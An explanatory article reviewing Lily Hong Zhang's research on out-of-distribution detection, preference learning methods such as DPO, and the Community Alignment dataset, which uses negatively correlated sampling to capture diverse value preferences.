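# Lily Hong Zhang's research on preference data and the Community Alignment dataset

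## Who is Lily Hong Zhang, and what did she study before preference data?

Lily Hong Zhang is a machine learning researcher who has worked on the reliability of generative models and, more recently, on how such models learn from human preferences. She and Smitha Milli are joint first authors of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which was posted in July 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, one of the field's main conferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that 21 language models give much the same kinds of answer where people's preferences differ, and they argue that the usual way of collecting preferences therefore misses part of what people want. With the paper, they released Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset whose candidate answers they varied on purpose.

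### Career

Zhang graduated from Harvard in 2017 with a degree in statistics and a minor in computer science. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Lily Zhang* page, she worked on text processing with deep learning and probabilistic methods at two start-ups, Indico Data Solutions and Gamalon. She then did a PhD at the Center on a DeepMind fellowship, advised by Rajesh Ranganath and Kyle Cranmer, and finished in 2025.

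The Community Alignment paper lists her affiliations as NYU and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. She is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the *Lily Zhang* page of Mather House, her undergraduate residence at Harvard. At DeepMind, she works on post-training for Gemini, meaning the stages of training after a model has learned from bulk text.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

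A program that sorts photographs of skin into benign and malignant will return one of those two labels even for a photograph of a carpet. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch inputs unlike the training data before anyone relies on the output. One natural approach uses a generative model, which learns a probability distribution over images and can assign a likelihood to any new image. If the likelihood is low, the system flags the image as unfamiliar.

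In practice this can fail badly. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes how a model trained only on pictures of clothing gives a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The same happens when a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles is tested on photographs of house numbers. On such pairs of datasets, the detector does worse than random guessing.

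One explanation was that the problem lay in the test, not the models. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input falls in the model's "typical set", the region from which nearly all of its samples come. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely long sequence of flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never comes up, because nearly every long sequence has about three quarters heads. Similarly, a model might assign high likelihood to an image of a digit but almost never generate one.

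In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argued against the typical-set explanation and blamed the models instead. The explanation requires the true distribution of clothing images to include digits. They thought this implausible, because nobody would expect to find a digit by sampling clothing photographs, however many they sampled. They also found the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If any one sequence in the set of typical coin sequences is replaced with all heads, the new set is exactly as small and slightly more probable, so smallness and high probability cannot be the reason for preferring the original.

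The paper also shows that a wrong model can detect unfamiliar data better than a perfect one if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. In one experiment, Zhang and her co-authors treated an existing image model as the true distribution, so that they knew its exact likelihoods, and trained a second model on 40,000 images drawn from it. They then used each model to tell the first model's images from photographs of celebrities' faces. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second model scored 0.98 and the first scored 0.96.

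The typical-set view could have these awkward consequences and still be correct. The paper's small calculation of how little error it takes to produce the failure is more persuasive. To apply it to clothing and digits, suppose there are a million possible clothing images, all equally likely, and ten thousand possible digit images, which the true distribution never produces. A perfect model gives each clothing image a probability of one in a million. If a slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability from clothing to digits, each clothing image drops to 0.99 in a million. The 1% is spread over only ten thousand digit images, so each gets one in a million, and every digit image is more probable than any clothing image.

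That model would still produce clothing 99 times out of 100, and its average log-likelihood on clothing would fall only from -13.8155 to -13.8255. If there were a hundred possible digit images instead of ten thousand, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough. So a model can generate images well and still be poor at detection. Real digits may well fit this pattern, because far fewer pixel combinations make a smooth image than a textured one.

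Zhang and colleagues concede that their key assumption, that the two kinds of image do not overlap, cannot be tested. Other researchers explain the same failure differently. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which seems more to explain how the error arises than to deny that there is one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average likelihood into a term for the mismatch between images and model and a term for the images' entropy, roughly their variety, and attributed the odd behaviour to the second. But if a model gave digits no probability, the mismatch would be infinite and low entropy could not make up for it, so the entropy effect seems to require that the model wrongly give digits some probability.

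The 2021 paper also shows that no detector that judges one input at a time can beat chance against every possible kind of unfamiliar data. Any such detector reduces each input to a score, and it is always possible to construct a different distribution with the same spread of scores. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the familiar data form a round cloud of points, and the score depends only on distance from the centre. Rotating each point around the centre until it lies on a single diagonal line turns the cloud into a line but leaves every score unchanged. Anyone who builds a detector therefore has to specify which kinds of unfamiliar data it is meant to detect.

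### Spurious correlations

Many detectors use a classifier instead of a generative model, and flag an input when the classifier's confidence in its label is low. These detectors can fail when the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier can do well on it by relying mainly on the background. It may then label a boat on a lake "waterbird" with high confidence, so the detector doesn't flag the image. Ming, Yin and Li had shown in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) that detection gets worse as the correlation in the training data gets stronger.

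Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to fix the classifier by reweighting its training examples. Each image's weight is the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label against the same background. If the two kinds of bird are equally common but 90% of the pictures over water show waterbirds, a waterbird over water gets a weight of about 0.56 and a landbird over water gets a weight of 5. In the reweighted data, the background no longer helps predict the kind of bird, so the classifier has to rely on the bird itself.

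They tested this on Waterbirds, using images with the familiar backgrounds but no bird as the unfamiliar inputs. On the measure described above, scaled to 100, the detector scored 82.14 with ordinary training and 86.86 with reweighting. In earlier tests by Ming, Yin and Li, five existing methods for coping with changed conditions had scored between 81.11 and 82.94 against a baseline of 80.98, so they had hardly helped. The 4.7-point gain from reweighting is based on four training runs, with a standard error of about 1.6 for each score. The improvement is real but not large, and it depends on knowing in advance which feature is misleading. They eased that requirement somewhat by showing that using the outer border of the picture in place of a background label gave comparable results.

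In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a toy problem to study why a classifier relies on the background when the bird itself is in plain view and determines the label. Each example had one feature that always gave the correct label, in both training and test data, a second feature ten times larger that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training, and 298 features of pure noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was under 40% on test data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

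Their explanation is based on the margin, the room to spare with which a model gets an example right. Standard training tends towards the solution that gives every example a minimum margin with the smallest possible weights. A large shortcut feature provides that margin with small weights for nine examples in ten, and the model fits the remaining tenth by memorising noise. They proposed training objectives that penalise excess margin, so that all examples end up with about the same margin. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the objective. The proofs cover only linear models on the toy problem, and the image results are averages of two runs.

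The field has since moved on, and part of this approach has been criticised. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may label an aeroplane as one or the other with full confidence. Zhang and her co-authors had raised much the same objection in the 2021 paper, noting that such a classifier must extrapolate to inputs it has never seen. Reweighting stops the background from misleading the classifier but does not solve this deeper problem. The narrower problem of misleading backgrounds also remains open. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (NeurIPS 2025) tries to address it for correlations that nobody has identified beforehand.

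### From detection to preference training

Zhang's dissertation, *A Probabilistic Perspective on the Reliability and Alignment of Generative Models* (2025), connects the early work on detection to later work on fine-tuning language models. Its abstract attributes the detection failures to estimation error from standard training, and gives this as the reason for turning to fine-tuning methods that go beyond imitating examples. A second part of the dissertation applies the detection work to particle physics, in a search for new kinds of particle jet. The abstract does not mention Community Alignment. The bibliography dblp lists several 2024 papers related to fine-tuning, including one on making small, targeted corrections to a language model and one on whether preference training teaches models to rank answers.

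A preference dataset is a collection of prompts with candidate answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Developers have one or more language models write a candidate set for each prompt, usually two to four answers, and an annotator picks one. They commonly produce the set by temperature sampling, in which the model writes each answer independently and a setting controls how random its choice of words is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One candidate answer might focus on the support the user's faith can offer, and another on the time healing takes.

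Four training methods come up repeatedly, and they use these records differently.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the preferred answers as examples to imitate and makes each of them more probable. It ignores the rejected ones.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
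- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It works on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a reward model or some other scorer rates them. Answers that beat the group's average become more likely, and the rest less so.

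RLHF, DPO and GRPO usually penalize a model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model from which preference training starts. Without the penalty, the model can drift into producing odd text that happens to score well.

Researchers often use a win rate to measure whether training worked. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The Community Alignment experiments compare each tuned model with the same model before tuning, so a win rate near 50% means that the training made little difference.

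The data can limit all of this before training begins. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin observe that developers often train reward models on a few public preference datasets, so a gap in one dataset can end up in many models. Aggregating annotators' preferences is a further limit. If six out of ten annotators choose the secular reply to the grieving user and four choose the religious one, a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice omits the preference of the other four.

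Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems that can serve people with different values and preferences. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) contrasts this aim with most earlier alignment work, which assumed for simplicity that everyone has the same preferences. Developers can pursue it by adapting the model to each user or region, combining conflicting preferences using rules from voting theory, or training the model so that the spread of its answers matches the spread of opinion in a population. Zhang and colleagues argue that all of these approaches depend on first being able to learn the differing preferences.

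## Do language models give a narrower range of answers than people want?

Zhang and colleagues report that many different language models give similar answers, and they call this "algorithmic monoculture". Earlier papers used the term more narrowly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan originally used it to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. For example, if every employer screens applicants with one program, all of them will reject an applicant with a bad score. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, asked whether monoculture leads to the same people getting the same outcomes from different decision-makers.

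### Values in everyday answers

The researchers compared answers with preferences on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

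The study applied these scales to ordinary requests. For the prompt "Help me talk to my mom," the traditional answer recommends deference, on the grounds that a parent deserves obedience and gratitude. The secular-rational answer treats the conversation as a problem to analyse by gathering information and comparing solutions. For a three-day itinerary in New York, the survival answer recommends famous landmarks and well-known restaurants and warns against unfamiliar neighbourhoods, while the self-expression answer suggests underground music venues and unusual boutiques.

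### What people chose

The researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged answers to ten prompts and wrote their own preferred answers to four more. The team started with four possible dimensions, including views on gender roles and individualism versus collectivism. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, so the main survey focused on them.

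For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, matched to the national population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. The team prepared 60 prompts and showed each person a random 20. Each prompt came with four short answers written by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default response, given without any instruction about values. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers written to express different values. Usually, two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced.

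A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, so someone who chose two secular-rational answers and one balanced answer scored 0.83. In every country the scores clustered around the balanced point, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

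The five countries looked much alike, and people differed far more within countries than between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The original Inglehart-Welzel questions covered topics on which countries differ widely, such as the importance of God, abortion and national pride.

### What the models wrote

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen, and let them answer freely. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced answer from the survey to determine which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. On the hand-labelled survey answers, its accuracy across the five languages was 80% to 84% for the secular-rational dimension and 88% to 91% for the self-expression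 dimension.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers report that these scores match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so the figure is not the share of people who liked the models' answers. It overstates the match in one respect, because it includes people whose scores are more extreme than any model's.

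The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival answers. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote in English about civic engagement and inclusivity, and in Hindi about removing economic barriers and saving time. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, had no consistent effect on the range of values.

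The researchers also checked sets of four candidate answers from the same model. On average across the models, only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. These figures are more relevant to preference datasets than the 41% figure, because annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown.

The judge's method may exaggerate the skew. The judge could declare a tie only when its confidence was exactly equal in both comparisons, so it assigned almost every neutral answer to one side. The labels also mix values with accuracy. One prompt asks how mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, came to be in human cells. The answer labeled traditional credits a "divine hand", while the default answer, labeled secular-rational, explains that they descend from bacteria. A model that always gives the bacterial explanation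 is narrow only because it answers a factual question correctly.

### How much do the survey scores show?

The main analysis of what people want from models excludes every choice of the default response, a model's ordinary answer. These were the majority of choices in the United States (61%), Italy (53%) and France (51%), and made up 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among the four answers would give 25%.

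Zhang and colleagues reply that including the default would unbalance the options, because it usually expressed the same values as one of the curated answers. People often had two secular-rational or two self-expression answers to choose from. When the researchers included the default, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still fell on the survival side. Scores on the traditional and secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

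This is a fair reason to report both analyses, but duplication cannot explain the default's popularity. If people wanted the three kinds of answer equally often, and the default were a second secular-rational answer, the two would split a third of the choices, about 17% each.

The published labels also only partly support the reply. They mark the default as secular-rational on most of the 18 prompts about that dimension, but as self-expression on only 4 of the 24 prompts about the other. Yet it was the self-expression scores that shifted when the default was included, so that analysis may have used different labels.

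A simpler explanation is that the default was often more useful. It is the only one of the four answers on changing a flat tyre that gives the steps. The self-expression answer suggests that changing a tyre can be "a meditative process". The same problem affects choices among the curated answers. One prompt asks how early to get up to exercise, shower, eat breakfast and hear a podcast before work. The survival answer adds up the times, and the self-expression answer asks what would nourish the user's body, mind and spirit. Someone who picks the first may just want to know when to set the alarm. The authors acknowledge that people may have judged the answers on grounds other than values.

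Chance is also a problem because each person makes few non-default choices. A person who saw 20 of the 60 prompts would get about six on the first dimension and eight on the second. If Americans chose the default 61% of the time on both, that person would make only about 2.3 non-default choices on the first and 3.1 on the second.

Averages of so few choices would vary between people even if everyone had the same preferences. Suppose every American was equally likely to choose one pole, the other pole or the balanced answer on every prompt. With two choices counted on a dimension, a third of people would score above 0.5 and a third below. With three choices, 37% would score above and 37% below. If the first dimension had two choices and the second had three, about half of people would land off-centre on both, spread evenly over the four combinations of values.

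People in the real survey may well differ in lasting ways, but the spread of scores does not establish this, and the appendix describes no correction for chance. One could check whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half. Chance might also help explain why the countries look so similar, since scores that were mostly noise would look much the same everywhere.

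The 41% figure has the same weakness. In the imaginary population, 42% would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions. If the models' lowest scores were close to 0.5, the result could be near 41% even if there were no differences between people. The paper's definition of the figure does not give the actual cut-offs, so the similarity between the two percentages may be a coincidence.

The models' scores are also much less noisy than the people's, because each model's score averages answers to all 18 or 24 prompts, while each person's averages only two or three. That alone would make the models look more tightly clustered.

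However, chance does not explain why the models fall to one side of the balanced point, or why sets of four lack traditional and survival answers. People did choose such answers when they were available. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models leave out answers some people would pick, but much weaker evidence that particular people consistently want them, which matters for anyone hoping to adapt a model to individual users.

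### Similar answers in other tasks

Other researchers have found that models give similar answers, though they didn't measure values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset called Infinity-Chat, with about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

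High similarity is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains after the correction. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so the original study could not show that models vary less than people do. The survey by Zhang and colleagues does include people, but it records which answers they chose, not what they would have written.

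Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each one 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in answers from 43 older models, but the models and the prompt wording differed, so the lower share is not clear evidence of improvement. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, which suggests that the models can produce alternatives they rarely offer by default.

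### Where the similarity comes from

Zhang and colleagues measured monoculture in finished models but did not test whether training on aggregated preferences causes it. That test would require comparing models that differ only in how their developers combined the preferences. Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open, and mention shared training data and training on text from other models as possible causes.

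*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper by a different group, offers a more specific explanation, called typicality bias. According to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), individual annotators tend to favour answers that a base model, one without preference training, is already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons does not remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would include their taste for conventional answers.

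A small calculation shows how this could narrow a model's answers. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from that model multiplies each probability by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales them to add up to 1. If the reward is just a typicality bonus, *α* times the logarithm of the original probability, training raises each probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β* before rescaling. With *α* four times as large as *β*, 60% and 40% become 88% and 12%, even if annotators don't disagree and no majority vote is taken.

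*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Preference comparisons are unlikely to be the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Karouzos and colleagues (2026) in which some model families lost most of their diversity during DPO and others during supervised fine-tuning, which does not use rejected answers. It also reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, so narrowing is not inevitable.

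*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) links a more extreme failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. When the prompt called for every option to be equally likely, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times more likely than the alternative, and doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times more likely. If models choose between values in even a roughly similar way, this would help explain why raising the temperature did not reliably give Zhang and colleagues a wider range of answers.

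## Why does training miss some preferences, and do more varied answers help?

A model can fail to learn a preference because the training method makes poor use of the comparisons in its dataset, or because the dataset lacks comparisons that would reveal the preference. The Community Alignment paper is about the second problem. Zhang earlier co-wrote two papers on the first problem, and their results affect how much one can expect from better data.

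### Wrong rankings that survive training

Models trained on comparisons often still give the rejected answer in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and five colleagues, including Zhang, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested a range of open models after preference training, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Most of the models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, where guessing would usually give 50%.

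Length accounts for some of this. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer answers get lower probabilities, but people tend to prefer them. On one dataset, four tuned models scored 40% to 42% on raw probabilities and 53% to 54% after a correction for length. The corrected score isn't clearly the better measure, because nobody knows how to make a model generate text according to the corrected probabilities.

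The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits what training can achieve, so 100% is not always the right standard. Chen and colleagues worked out what perfect training with RLHF or DPO would produce. They assumed that the training data contain the true share of raters who prefer each answer, and that these shares follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. If α is the share of raters who prefer an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, then

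ideal odds = reference odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

where the odds are the probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the other.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, but the reference model gives it only a tenth of the other's probability. With β = 1, the raters' preference multiplies the preferred answer's odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds rise from 0.1 to 0.4, so even the ideal model ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 4 to the tenth power, and the odds become about 105,000 to 1. The ideal model ranks the pair correctly at any β below about 0.6.

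At odds of 105,000 to 1, the model would almost never give the answer that a fifth of raters prefer, which is a problem for pluralism. It would reproduce the 80/20 split if it initially gave both answers equally often and β were 1, but developers commonly use a much smaller β. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice worsens the problem, because training then treats 80% support as unanimous.

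Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy for the four tuned models over a range of β. The medians ran from 73% to 99%, and the models' actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower. The idealised figures may be somewhat high. The formula gives infinite odds when all raters agree, so the team substituted a share just below 1. But a unanimous vote among a few raters can overstate how one-sided a preference is.

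To see where the shortfall arises, they trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss improved mostly because training widened the gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Their second theorem shows how the loss can fall while a ranking stays wrong. DPO measures how much the model has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, starting from the reference model's odds. If those odds go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, they have improved a hundredfold, but the model still prefers the rejected answer. The theorem gives the exact loss a model must reach on a pair to rank the pair correctly, and that loss is lower when the reference model's odds are worse.

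Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. With β = 0.1 and reference odds of 1 to 10, the loss only has to fall to 0.58 for the model to rank the pair correctly. Small differences between words compound over a whole answer, though. If two answers have 300 words each and every word of the preferred one is 10% less probable than its counterpart, the odds are about 1 to 53 trillion, and the loss has to fall to 0.04 for the ranking to be correct. This fits the paper's observation that the hardest pairs to learn had much longer answers than the easy ones.

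### Later fixes

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this problem "premature satisfaction". In their example, a model has closed two thirds of the log-odds gap on a wrongly ranked pair. It still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the pair's training weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Their fix, a one-line change to DPO, treats the reference model as neutral on any pair it ranks wrongly. This improved scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by an average of 41% relative to DPO. A better reference model would not have been enough, since even the strongest they examined ranked about 45% of training pairs wrongly.

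*FocalPO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, concentrating training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a constraint that pushes the model to favour the human-preferred answer outright. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same goal only if the ideal RLHF model ranks every pair correctly. This seems too strong, because both methods have the same ideal odds of 0.4 in the example with β = 1. The condition therefore appears to mark where their shared target gets a ranking wrong, not where the targets diverge.

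The mix of comparisons can also skew DPO's results. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy model with three answers, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single adjustable setting that makes the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO made the second answer, which was the best, the least likely of the three, and the average reward fell below its starting value. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best answer became the most likely. Real language models are far more flexible, but they also use the same settings for different answers, so a frequent comparison can affect an answer that it doesn't include.

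### Rankings and win rates

A model with poor ranking accuracy can still write answers that people like. Suppose it gives the preferred answer in a pair a probability of one in a trillion and the rejected answer ten in a trillion. It ranks the pair wrongly, but it will almost never write either answer, and its win rate depends on what it writes instead. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, while the model was close to its starting point. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. DPO's own measure of accuracy compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that high accuracy on this measure does not by itself establish that the generated answers have improved.

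Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that a win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data alone can justify. They set two conditions. First, if the model and its rival each always give one fixed answer, the model's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. Second, the score must weight the model's answers by how often it gives them, and prompts and rival answers by how often they occur. The paper proves that only a win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it counts answers that the model hardly ever gives.

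DPO's loss also fails, because a model can improve its ranking of the pairs in the dataset while shifting probability towards bad answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rates to choose which version of a model to keep. RLHF comes closer to optimising a win rate directly, but in their experiments it did much worse than the theory predicted. Perfect preference labels did not fix this. In one setting, the win rate was 42% with perfect labels and 70% with a learned reward model. The success of the optimisation predicted the results better than the choice of objective did.

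The second condition rules out any measure that rewards variety for its own sake. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one, and a rival model gives each reply half the time. Against that rival, a model that always gives the secular reply wins 55% of comparisons, while one that gives the two replies in a 60/40 split wins 51%. A single overall win rate is therefore higher for a model that gives everyone the majority's answer. The Community Alignment experiments avoid this problem by using a separate win rate for each value.

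### How variety limits what a model can learn

The Community Alignment paper cites another result from Zhang and Ranganath, about supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers. For each answer a model might give to a prompt, there is some probability that people would prefer it to another answer drawn from the same model. If fine-tuning reaches its target, the expected win rate over the original model is 50% plus twice the variance of these probabilities, averaged over prompts. If people like all the model's answers equally, the variance is zero and fine-tuning doesn't raise the win rate above 50%.

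Suppose an annotator always prefers a spiritual reply to a secular one, and a model writes only these two kinds. If the model gives the spiritual reply half the time, fine-tuning on the annotator's choices raises its share to 75%, and the new model's win rate is 62.5%. If the model starts at 5%, fine-tuning raises the share only to 9.75%, for a win rate of 52.4%. The annotator's preference is equally strong in both cases, but the dataset seldom records it in the second.

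Larger candidate sets help less than one might hope. If each answer has a 5% chance of being spiritual, four independent draws include a spiritual answer only 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and reaching 90% would take 45 draws. The 18.5% is close to the 15% average that Zhang and colleagues measured for traditional answers, which four draws would produce if each had a 4% chance of being traditional. Drawing from several models adds little if they all favor the same kinds of answers.

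In negatively correlated (NC) sampling, including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short prompt: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by an instruction on how to mark where each response begins. The prompt doesn't name any particular values. The model writes all four responses in one go, so it can take the earlier ones into account when writing the later ones.

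GPT-4o's four independent answers to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and included much the same question. With the NC prompt, one answer proposed talking through the task, another suggested five minutes of work, and a third made a case for slowing down to enjoy a conversation. Across the models, the NC prompt raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

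### Does training on varied answers work better?

To test whether this variety improves training, Zhang and colleagues used the opening prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM drew on 1,500 people and focused on conversations about values, so a failure to learn values from it would be hard to blame on irrelevant topics. The team split its prompts into 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and compared three sources of candidate answers:

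- independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B;
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from 21 models;
- NC sampling from Llama-3.3-70B.

A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, simulating an annotator who cared only about that value. These choices replaced those of PRISM's annotators. The researchers then tried to teach this preference to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, the last two after a round of fine-tuning. They also tried prompt steering, which puts ten examples of chosen answers in the model's instructions and involves no training. The same judge compared each adapted model with the original.

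The win rates after DPO were as follows.

| Value taught | Llama model | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
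| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

NC sampling performs much better in every row. The comparison with independent draws from the same Llama model better isolates the effect of the sampling method, because PRISM's original answers also differ in length and in the models that generated them.

The paper's summary is a little more favourable than its full results. It reports that fine-tuning raised win rates from near chance to around 70% to 90%. But some of the independent-sampling results were already well above chance, and six of the 24 NC results for the trained models were below 65%. Five of those six were for secular-rational values, where supervised fine-tuning reached only 57.0% on the smaller model and 55.3% on the larger. The models already leaned secular-rational, which may have left less to teach, but that can't be the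 whole explanation, because they also leaned towards self-expression and some of the largest gains were on that value.

The paper also reports improvements for every method and value, but there is an exception. When the researchers steered the 8B model towards survival values with examples in the prompt, its win rate was 42.8% with NC answers and 49.4% with answers from 21 models. Both are below 50%, so the examples made the model less survival-oriented by the judge's standard. For the 70B model, the figures were 53.0% and 52.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

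Ties make the win rates harder to interpret. The judge could declare a tie when a value was irrelevant to both answers, and a tie counted as half a point for each. The paper doesn't give the number of ties, but one can estimate it from the standard errors, assuming one comparison per test prompt. By this estimate, the 81.2% for traditional values consists of roughly 63% wins, 37% ties and hardly any losses, while the 48.9% from independent sampling is almost all ties. Training on independently sampled answers seems to have left the model's values nearly unchanged, which matches the authors' reading of sample outputs.

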